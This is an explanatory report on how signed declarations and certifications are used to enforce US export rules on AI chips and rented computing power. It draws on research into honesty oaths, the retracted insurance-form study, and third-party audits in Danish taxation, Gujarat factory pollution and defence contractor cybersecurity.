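# Signed declarations as a way to enforce rules on AI chips and computing power

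## Signed declarations and the rules on AI chips

An attestation, or declaration, is a signed statement in which a person or firm says something is true or promises to do something. Rules on AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models, use attestations at nearly every step of the trade. A chip designer declares how fast a chip is, an exporter declares who will receive it, and a data centre declares who rents it. Officials rely on these statements because companies have the information, often in countries where officials cannot freely send inspectors.

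The most complete working examples are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These set out which goods a company needs a government licence to export, send from one foreign country to another, or transfer to a new holder within a country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) first controlled advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the performance limits and covered more countries. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. BIS never enforced it. The agency's head told his officers not to in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance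 Guidance*, and BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, if the exporter certifies a list of facts about the chips and the buyer. The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 covers computing power that data centres abroad rent to companies from China and other restricted countries (The National Law Review, 2026).

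### Attestation, certification and verification in one sale

Suppose an American exporter wants to sell a thousand H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, which will rent them out to its own customers. Under the EAR, the Shanghai company is the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the goods. The company writes the exporter a letter, called an attestation, in which it promises to keep military users off the chips and describes its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips.

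The exporter then signs statements of its own in the licence application, for instance that the chips fall below a set speed and that no military user will have remote access to them. These statements are certifications, which are attestations that a rule requires as a condition of a licence, a sale or an exemption. If the exporter leaves them out, BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence.

Verification means checking an attestation against evidence that the signer does not control. Before the thousand chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of its own choosing and confirm their speed and memory. The laboratory's certificate is also a signed declaration, but it is based on the laboratory's own tests, and BIS bars the laboratory from any stake in the deal beyond its fee. BIS also undertakes to confirm parts of the exporter's certifications itself,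 using methods it chooses. Laboratory tests can establish how fast the chips are, but not how the Shanghai company will treat military customers next year.

Hardware attestation is a cryptographic message in which a chip proves its identity or state with a secret key stored inside it. It shares little except the name with the declarations discussed here, because no person vouches for anything. After delivery, such a message from one of the thousand chips could show that this particular chip is running and what software it has loaded, but not who is paying for its time or for what purpose.

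### Four kinds of claim

The evidence that could expose a false declaration depends on the kind of claim it makes. "This chip is below the limit" is a claim of present fact, and anyone who holds the chip can test it, on the day of signing or years later. A laboratory measurement or the designer's own specifications could contradict it. However, a designer can publish figures without attesting to them. AMD (2026) uses a formula from the EAR to calculate performance figures for its processors, which exporters may find useful, but states beside them that it gives no warranty of their accuracy.

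A promise such as "we will not resell" becomes true or false only after the buyer signs it. Evidence that the buyer broke it might be a customs record of an onward shipment, a serial number that turns up in another country, or an empty rack on the day of an inspection. Proof that the chips moved does not prove that the buyer lied, since the buyer may have meant the promise and later changed its mind. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to take part in in-person inspections, which can reveal a broken promise, according to the news outlet GZERO Media. Moving goods to a user or place other than the declared one is called diversion. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Singapore and Malaysia were investigating a suspected case, in which servers or chips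 routed through Malaysia may have been sent on elsewhere.

A signer who declares that "our customer is not Chinese-owned" is making a claim about another company. Evidence against the claim could come from a company register, a parent company's annual report, or a payment from an unexpected bank account. US rules restrict any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (the EAR's Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). A company based in Singapore is therefore restricted if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

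A signer can honestly make a false declaration because its customer lied to it. To deal with this, the EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, along with actual knowledge. Officials can infer knowledge from warning signs that a company ignored, so a supplier gains nothing by not asking questions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the November 2026 rule as going further and presuming that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre will not answer questions about its customers.

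The hardest claims to check are negatives, such as "no other chips were used". One piece of contrary evidence can be enough to refute such a claim, such as a purchase invoice, an engineer's testimony, or an electricity bill too large for the declared equipment. But to confirm the claim, an inspector needs a complete inventory of what the signer had, and the signer usually draws up that inventory. Rule writers tend to respond by asking for less. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposed US procurement rule under which government contractors would certify, after a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains, that their products contain no semiconductors from suppliers with ties to certain foreign governments. It is much easier for an auditor to find out whether the inquiry took place than to prove that the products contain no such semiconductors.

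Outside records can help check declarations. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures are also declarations, but a customs office and a power company would normally have their own records to compare them with. Nvidia specifies a maximum of 700 watts for each H100 chip, so seven hundred of them would draw at most about 490 kilowatts. An operator that declared seven hundred H100s but drew several megawatts would need to explain the difference, even after allowing for cooling and other equipment.

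Declarations often mix these kinds of statement in one sentence. The exporter's certification that no military user will have remote access to the chips is a promise, a claim about someone else and a negative claim. Testing the hardware in a laboratory would not help verify any of this.

### Total processing performance

Most of the US chip rules depend on one present fact about a chip, its speed. BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles).

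The H100 makes a good worked example. Nvidia lists its main version, the H100 SXM, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. In an earlier datasheet, Nvidia (2024) explained that asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the speed is half as high without it. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, so the sum is

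1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from changing the result by quoting the speed of a different kind of operation. At 16 bits the H100 does half as many operations a second as at 8 bits, about 990 trillion, so the product is the same.

The asterisk matters legally because the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of a sale to China only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is within a set limit. The H100 passes the TPP test at 15,832, but someone who used the advertised 3,958 would calculate 31,664, well over the limit. The TPP also depends on the variant, and the H100 NVL, which has a lower listed speed, comes to about 13,400. Two honest signers can therefore give different numbers for "an H100" unless the form specifies the formula, the version and the mode of operation.

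For a group of chips, BIS uses aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPPs, according to the EAR text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. By the figure above, it takes 758 H100s to exceed that amount, or 95 servers if each holds eight chips, as is common. TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, cited by The Vanguard USA, is consistent with this but not with the sparsity figure.

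TPP is a rate, unlike training compute, which is the total work that goes into making a model. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed for a day would do about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, though real jobs fall short of that peak. A cap on TPP therefore limits how fast a customer can compute, but the customer can still accumulate a large total by running the chips for longer.

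### Who knows what along the supply chain

An AI chip passes through many companies before anyone trains a model on it. The designer, such as Nvidia, knows how fast the chip is in every mode and which buyers it was meant for. The intended buyers matter legally because BIS's criteria include what the chip was designed or marketed for, along with its total performance and performance density (roughly, performance per unit of chip area). The *A Growing Yard* project at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has sorted more than 900 chip products by these three criteria.

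The foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, works from the designer's layout files. Its engineers can see the chip's size and manufacturing process, but they can't always tell how the finished product will perform, because that also depends on clock speed, memory and how many pieces of silicon a packaging firm later joins together. They also can't see the designer's sales plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries and packaging firms. The foundry knows how many chips it made for the designer in total, which no company further down the supply chain knows.

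A server maker such as Super Micro buys chips and builds them into servers, so its staff know which chip went into which server. The distributor that takes delivery mostly relies on boxes and labels, which can be removed. GZERO Media reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers loosened labels and serial numbers with a hairdryer and showed inspectors dummy servers. But the distributor knows who paid, what route the goods took and where the rest of the consignment went. A data centre that buys a few racks from the distributor sees only its own order.

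Remote access means using the chips in another company's data centre without taking delivery of them. Once the servers are running, the data centre's operator knows which chips are installed and which customer's account is using them, while the customer sees a login and an invoice. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice.

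The cloud customer knows on whose behalf it is renting, which the data centre may not. For example, the customer might be a Singapore company that trains models for a client in China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that the new rule covers this case even though the customer is neither based nor organised in a restricted country. The AI developer, at the end of the chain, knows what it trained, on what data, with how much computing power and for whom, but may know nothing about how the chips reached the data centre.

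Companies nearer the top of the supply chain therefore know more about the hardware but less about how it is used. This is awkward for BIS, because it has the most power over the exporter at the top, while the developer at the bottom holds many of the facts that BIS cares about. Declarations pass those facts up the chain: the developer tells the cloud customer, the cloud customer tells the data centre, the data centre tells its supplier, and the exporter tells BIS. Only the developer is stating a fact about itself. An exporter that certifies who will use its chips may be repeating an answer that has passed through three other companies, each of which stood to lose business if the answer was unfavourable.

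## Does signing a declaration make people more honest?

When a cloud company signs a promise to keep military users off its chips, the signature can matter because the company fears punishment for lying. It might also matter because people find it harder to lie after promising not to. If this second effect were large, it would be valuable to regulators, since it costs almost nothing and needs no inspectors. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure it in experiments that pay people according to results they report themselves. Only some participants are asked to sign a promise to be honest, and liars usually go unpunished.

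### Signing at the top of the form

For years the best-known result came from *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, in which Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a statement of truth before filling in a form than if they sign it afterwards. They argued that an early signature makes people think about ethics before they can cheat. Their evidence was two small laboratory experiments, on 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment on 13,488 customers of a US car insurer. Customers wrote down their cars' odometer readings and signed a promise, at either the top or the bottom of the form, that the information was true. Drivers often have a reason to understate the reading, since insurers tend to charge more for cars that cover more miles. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400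 more miles, or 10.3%, than those who signed at the bottom.

Governments tried the idea on their own forms. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) report in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* that one local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time moving a signature box. Their team, which included all five people who wrote the 2012 paper, found no benefit from signing first in six experiments with 5,794 people. The most direct test repeated the 2012 paper's first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. Participants solved number puzzles, then claimed their earnings and travel costs on a form that looked like a tax return. Those who signed at the top cheated about as often, and by about as much, as those who signed at the bottom.

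Kristal and colleagues also noticed in the old insurance data that, before the experiment began, the cars of customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had about 15,000 more miles on them than the other group's cars. Random assignment of so many people should not produce a gap that large, so the team suspected that the randomisation had failed. They posted the data online.

A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and, together with the blog Data Colada, showed that someone had fabricated it. Most drivers cover a moderate distance and a few drive much further, but in this file every distance from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven more than that. Thousands of customers had supposedly written their readings by hand, yet the readings showed no sign of rounding. Half of the starting mileages for customers' first cars were in a different typeface,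 and these looked like copies of the other half with a random amount of up to 1,000 miles added. Data Colada could not tell from the file who had fabricated the data. The journal published its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* on 13 September 2021.

All this concerns where people sign. Kristal and colleagues deliberately drew no conclusion about whether people are more honest if they sign than if they don't. In one of their six experiments, some participants signed nothing and reported about the same results as those who signed at the bottom, but the team thought this was too little evidence.

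### Twenty-one oaths and a tax game

A much larger experiment compared promising with not promising. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US through an online platform. The team's preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), describes the game in detail. Players sorted odd and even numbers against the clock and earned a penny for every second left over, about 49 pence each on average. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as tax, which went to the Red Cross. A player's final payment was

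actual income − 0.35 × reported income.

A player who earned £1 kept 65 pence if they reported all of it and the whole pound if they reported nothing, with no penalty for lying. The computer had just shown players their true income, so they could guess that the researchers knew it too, and some may have told the truth to avoid embarrassment.

Experts in dishonesty research proposed 98 ways of using an oath and narrowed them to 20. The team added a plain promise to provide honest information in the study. Each player received one of these 21 oaths or none. Half of those with an oath agreed to it by ticking a box and half by retyping it. They could also leave it blank and continue, and about 2% did.

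The team measured compliance as the share of true income that a player reported. It averaged 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% across all the oaths. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the team found that ten of the 21 oaths reliably raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table gives the raw averages for some of the oaths. Subtracting these averages gives slightly different gains from those above, which the team calculated with a statistical model.

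| What the player promised or acknowledged | Average compliance | Players who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study (plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| To be honest in reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain oath, and that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain oath, and that lying takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
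| Plain oath, and that misreporting is a kind of fraud | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| Plain oath, and that most people think honest reporting is right | 87.0% | 24.3% |
| Plain oath, sworn upon the player's honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain oath, and that the player is an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Plain oath, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most successful oath named the exact act in which people were tempted to lie. It cut lost tax from 21.9% to 11.6% of the amount due, and the share of players who reported no income from 9.4% to 4.8%. Oaths that spelled out the rule or defined dishonesty also did well. Other reliable versions included a reminder that honesty was the player's responsibility, a statement that 89% of earlier participants had been honest, and an oath written by ChatGPT. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little. Even after taking the most successful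 oath, nearly one player in five underreported, typically gaining less than 17 pence.

The ranking of the wordings is less certain than the general benefit. The plain oath did not reliably work better than no oath, and none of the other 20 oaths reliably worked better than the plain one after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The best of 21 results is also likely to be partly due to luck. When Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate of the top oath's effect fell from 8.5 points to 7.4.

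Experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work. The team asked 34 of its own members, 29 outside behavioural scientists, 99 people in finance and insurance, and 167 members of the public to predict the results. No group correctly predicted which oath would work best. The correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.07 for the team's own experts and 0.18 for the public. The behavioural scientists predicted the size of the effects more accurately than the public, with an average error of about four points compared with nearly nine. A lawyer who drafts a certification by instinct probably can't predict any better which words will affect the signer.

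Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper, were also among this study's many authors. But Janis Zickfeld handled and analysed the data, and the team registered its main analyses in advance and posted its data for others to check.

The experiment does not show what made the oaths work. Players who saw "misreporting is forbidden" learned a rule as well as making a promise, and Zickfeld and colleagues did not test the same words without the promise. Nobody signed by hand, either. Ticking a box worked nearly as well as retyping the oath on average, but for the best oath, retyping raised compliance by 12.6 points and ticking by only 5.0. *Honesty pledges*, a preprint by Peer, Mazar and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in four online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Those who copied out a pledge cheated less, while those who only read it and agreed mostly behaved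 as if they had made no pledge.

Earlier research had suggested larger benefits. *Committed (dis)honesty*, a 2024 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 124 results on oaths and pledges. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from one another. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and correcting for that lowered the figure to as little as 0.14, according to Zickfeld and colleagues. In the tax game, the average effect was 0.09, and the best oath's effect was 0.20.

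### When a pledge made cheating worse

Universities often ask students to sign a promise not to cheat. Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, tested such a promise at a German business school and found that it doubled cheating.

The researchers randomly assigned students to lecture halls and seats for two compulsory first-year exams, each with 30 multiple-choice questions. In some halls but not others, the cover sheet carried a declaration that the student would not use unauthorised materials, or give or take unauthorised help. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, supervisors in every hall read out the same rules and warned that cheats would fail. Because students who signed learned nothing new about the rules or the penalty, the exam isolates the effect of the promise itself better than the tax game does.

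Cagala and colleagues detected copying by comparing the answers of students sitting next to each other with those of students sitting apart. Neighbours who copy will share more answers, including wrong ones, than chance and ability would explain. Under normal supervision, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs copied. The researchers found no cheating in a separate group that took the exam under close supervision, with one supervisor for every 8.4 students instead of every 44.2.

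The researchers' follow-up experiments suggested that the promise not to cheat encouraged cheating by weakening the norm of honesty. A student who has to sign a special promise may conclude that many classmates cheat, and feel less bound by the rule. An earlier version of the work, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), reported that weaker students accounted for the increase, and that some may have resented the restriction and pushed back against it.

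Later experiments did not reproduce the harm. In *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 700 people to report a number drawn by a computer, and paid €5 to anyone who reported a five. Some participants first signed a statement acknowledging ethical principles. Others signed a promise to follow the rules, with a warning that the laboratory could exclude rule-breakers from future experiments. About 32% of people lied, whether they signed the first statement, the second or neither. An earlier version of this project found that ethical wording reduced lying and threats increased it, but the effects disappeared after the researchers redesigned the experiment and registered it in advance.

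The exam result therefore shows that a pledge can backfire, but not that it usually does. In the tax game, average compliance was higher under each of the 21 oaths than with no oath. The best estimate from all these experiments is that a promise improves honesty slightly on average, and sometimes not at all.

### From a tax game to an export office

An export officer who certifies that no military user will have remote access to a shipment of chips is in a very different position from someone sorting numbers at home, but there are reasons to expect some of the effect to carry over. Most export officers presumably think of themselves as honest. According to a leading theory of dishonesty, such people cheat only as far as they can excuse it to themselves, and a promise that names the exact act removes some of the excuses. Export certifications tend to be specific, like the oath that worked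 best. For example, the American rule of January 2026 requires the exporter to vouch for a chip's speed and for who will be able to use it.

There is also a little evidence from people closer to business. In the experiment reported in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering participants a truth-telling oath cut dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though a drop that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the offer had no effect. The effect was strongest on lies that benefited the sender at someone else's expense, which is the kind that matters here. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) argues for using oaths in firms, but one of the school's researchers worked on the tax game, so the article is not fully independent of that study. Government trials with businesses have also reported gains, but one of the best known,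 on British sales-tax returns, used a declaration that threatened fines and prosecution, so we can't tell whether businesses responded out of conscience or fear of punishment.

The comparison with chip exports is weaker because the experiments involved much less money. A typical player could gain 17 pence by lying, and even in the best-paid experiment by Kristal and colleagues, a participant could earn only about $40 on top of a small fee. An order for a thousand advanced chips is worth millions of dollars. The export officer won't pocket that money, but may lose a bonus or a job if the sale falls through. Players also knew that lying took money from the Red Cross, and an oath that reminded them of this was one of the more effective ones, whereas an officer who conceals a doubtful customer may see no victim.

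Repetition may also weaken a declaration's effect, since an officer may sign the same certification many times a year. Peer and colleagues had people perform two tasks with a short delay between them. The benefit of reading a pledge faded by the second task, while the benefit of copying it out lasted longer. Repeating the pledge helped to restore its effect, which is encouraging for rules that require a new certification with each licence application. But the delay in the experiment was short, and it is hard to know whether an officer still thinks about the words on the fiftieth form. Pasting in text from the previous application is also much closer to ticking a box than to copying out a pledge.

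Legal wording may also make a declaration less effective at encouraging honesty. Specific wording helps when it describes the temptation plainly, as "when reporting my final income" did. A legal certification can be just as specific but hard to read because of its defined terms, exceptions and phrases such as "to the best of my knowledge". These protect a signer who makes an honest mistake, but they also let a less honest signer feel truthful while leaving out something important. In the tax game, more players declined the two longest oaths than the others. A company's lawyers might still reasonably want the long version because they are writing for a court.

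Every player knew their own income, while an export officer often has to pass on a customer's answer. If that answer is false, an oath can make the officer more careful but doesn't give him the correct one. Loyalty to colleagues might weaken the oath further. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues (2023) found in a series of experiments that an oath worked slightly less well when people also felt committed to a partner. The difference was small enough to be chance, so this is weak evidence that colleagues undermine an oath. An export officer also has a boss and a sales target, which could exert more pressure than a partner in an experiment.

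The most serious objection is that a smuggler can choose who signs, or set up a company just to sign, whereas experimenters assign oaths at random, so their signers are a fair sample of participants. Some hesitant buyers may drop out when they see the form, which is useful, but those who remain will include the people who always intended to lie. Even in the tax game, 4.8% of players reported no income after taking the most effective oath. Halving the number of complete liars is an excellent result for a tax authority, because it recovers roughly half of the money they would have kept. It would help export control less, because one determined buyer with a false declaration can obtain a thousand chips, and can try again under another company's name if an honest officer turns it away.

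Field trials could reduce some of these doubts. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the tax-game study, told Scientific American in early 2025 that researchers still needed to repeat the results in other cultures and in the field (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*). Zickfeld was then discussing a trial with a local hospital of whether an oath would persuade more patients to return borrowed equipment. That would test the effect outside a game, but still on individuals who know whether they are telling the truth. A test closer to chip exports would randomly vary the wording of certifications across licence applications and compare the answers with the results of later inspections of a random sample of buyers.

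## What firms do when nobody checks their declarations

The most reliable way to learn how often declarations are false is to inspect a random sample of the people or firms that signed them. Danish tax officials did this with thousands of taxpayers, and researchers in India did something similar with the pollution reports of several hundred factories. American defence contractors, suppliers of telecoms equipment and AI companies are closer to the chip trade, but the evidence on them is weaker because investigators examined small or unrepresentative groups of firms or had to rely on what the firms published.

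### A second record of the same income

Danish employers report wages to the tax authority, so officials can easily spot a wage earner who understates them, but a self-employed plumber often supplies the only figure that officials have. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much this difference matters. The tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Since the auditors did not pick people who looked suspicious, their findings are a fair guide to taxpayers in general.

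The auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so total evasion was modest. The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

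Most Danes seem to pay their taxes because they have little opportunity to cheat. If honesty were the reason, they would have declared both kinds of income equally well. People who run their own businesses may differ from wage earners in other ways, so the second record may not explain the whole gap. But auditors can't trace every cash payment, so evasion on self-reported income was probably higher than they found.

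A second record helps to check a declaration only if whoever keeps it has no reason to help the signer lie. A Danish employer normally deducts wages from its own taxable profit, so it gains nothing by hiding them. The chip trade often lacks such an independent record. When an exporter passes a data centre's answer on to BIS, the two statements agree only because the exporter copied the answer, and both companies make money if BIS believes them. A power company's meter readings are more like the Danish wage records, because the power company has less reason to help the data centre lie.

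### When the factory pays the auditor

When regulators have no second record to check a declaration against, they often make the firm hire an outside auditor to create one. The High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered this in 1996 for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the state's Pollution Control Board.

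The board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. No audit team could take on more than 15 factories a year, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these strict rules, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor, and judging by prices, many probably did. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories reported paying an average of about 24,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

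Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced, typically within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old rules, whose auditors had not been warned that this might happen.

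Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and put 73% at between 75% and 100% of that limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that narrow band. If the auditors' cluster had come from factories cleaning up exactly as much as the law required, the colleges would have found it too. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just inside the limit than to visit a clean factory and prove it was clean.

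The table combines water and air pollutants. The figures are approximate because they come from a statistical model that adjusts for region.

| Rules for the factory | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random auditor, central pay and re-measurement | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

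The new rules eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limits.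 These penalties were a credible threat, since the board had disconnected about one factory in ten from water or electricity in the year before the experiment.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive had its own effect. The parts also probably depend on each other. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will win auditors business even when their readings are randomly re-measured. Auditors assigned at random will still be tempted to make up figures if the regulator pays them less than the work costs.

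The conflict of interest is the part of the Gujarat trial most relevant to chips. A laboratory that tests chips bound for China may earn only its fee, but the fee was enough to corrupt the reports there.

### Defence contractors score their own security

American defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified military information. The Pentagon requires them to protect it by following a standard called NIST SP 800-171, which contains 110 requirements, such as limits on who can log in to a system. The deadline for compliance was 31 December 2017, according to slides by government assessors at the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC, 2020). Government assessors began pilot checks only in June 2019, and that November the Pentagon published a method for contractors to score themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for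 each requirement it has not met, so its score can be negative.

Contractors' own scores suggest that few had finished the work by the deadline. In a survey by Merrill Research, the average self-reported score was below zero in every year before 2025, then rose to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). The cybersecurity company CyberSheath paid for the survey, so it isn't neutral evidence, but contractors have little reason to invent bad scores. The Pentagon allowed contractors to write a plan for the requirements they had not yet met, so a contractor with a poorly protected network could honestly report a low score.

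The accuracy of the scores is harder to establish. The DoD OIG, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent implementation of the standard. These reports describe a recurring problem but, unlike the Danish audits of taxpayers, don't provide an overall failure rate. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the share of contractors who were highly confident in their self-assessed readiness fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Their security may have got worse, but it seems more likely that they examined it more carefully as outside checks approached.

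That outside check was part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. In its detailed proposal for the programme, DoD (2023) said it needed an assessment mechanism to ensure that contractors had put the required measures in place. Contractors already had to meet the standard for most of the sensitive information, and the main change was that many of them would have to prove it to an outsider. Government assessors would inspect contractors at the highest level of the programme, and private companies would do most of the other inspections.

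Contractors choose and pay these private assessors, as factories did in Gujarat before its reform. The Pentagon tried to limit the danger by requiring an accreditation body to authorise each assessment company, and by having government assessors from DCMA, a defence agency, evaluate the companies too. DCMA says that only its assessors are allowed to do this. But a later audit by the DoD OIG found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that the accreditation body authorised only companies that met all the requirements. Unlike the Gujarat reform, the programme also did not assign assessors at random or pay them centrally.

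Early results suggest that assessors did not pass every contractor that paid them. The trade news site MeriTalk reported on a survey in which 63% of the contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all of them had used an outside adviser or service provider to prepare. If even well-prepared contractors often needed a second attempt, some had probably scored themselves too generously, although the survey did not compare their earlier scores with the assessors' findings.

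In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, which it had planned to extend to many more contracts in November. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*, reported that self-assessment would continue. On 3 September the department made the pause binding on its contracting officers, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The main reason was cost. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor.

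The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also objected that compliance is a check at one point in time and does not amount to security. This criticism of the standard is fair, but it applies at least as much to a score the contractor calculates for itself.

Some checks remained during the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors, in which 78.2% of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had it, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said that the larger contractors they supply had paused their own requirements. The percentages fit a sample of only about 64 firms, so they are rough. Still, a powerful company in a supply chain can demand checks that the government doesn't, as Nvidia does when it inspects buyers' sites.

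Contractors also remain liable for false scores under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from firms that knowingly make false claims for payment. MeriTalk reports that 84% of contractors in another survey worried about liability for an inaccurate score.

### Suppliers who certify that nothing is banned

The closest American precedent for a declaration about chips is the one federal suppliers make about telecoms equipment. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 prohibits federal agencies from buying telecoms or video surveillance equipment made by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, or by their subsidiaries and affiliates. Agencies also may not contract with firms that use such equipment. Suppliers declare in a government database whether they sell or use any of it.

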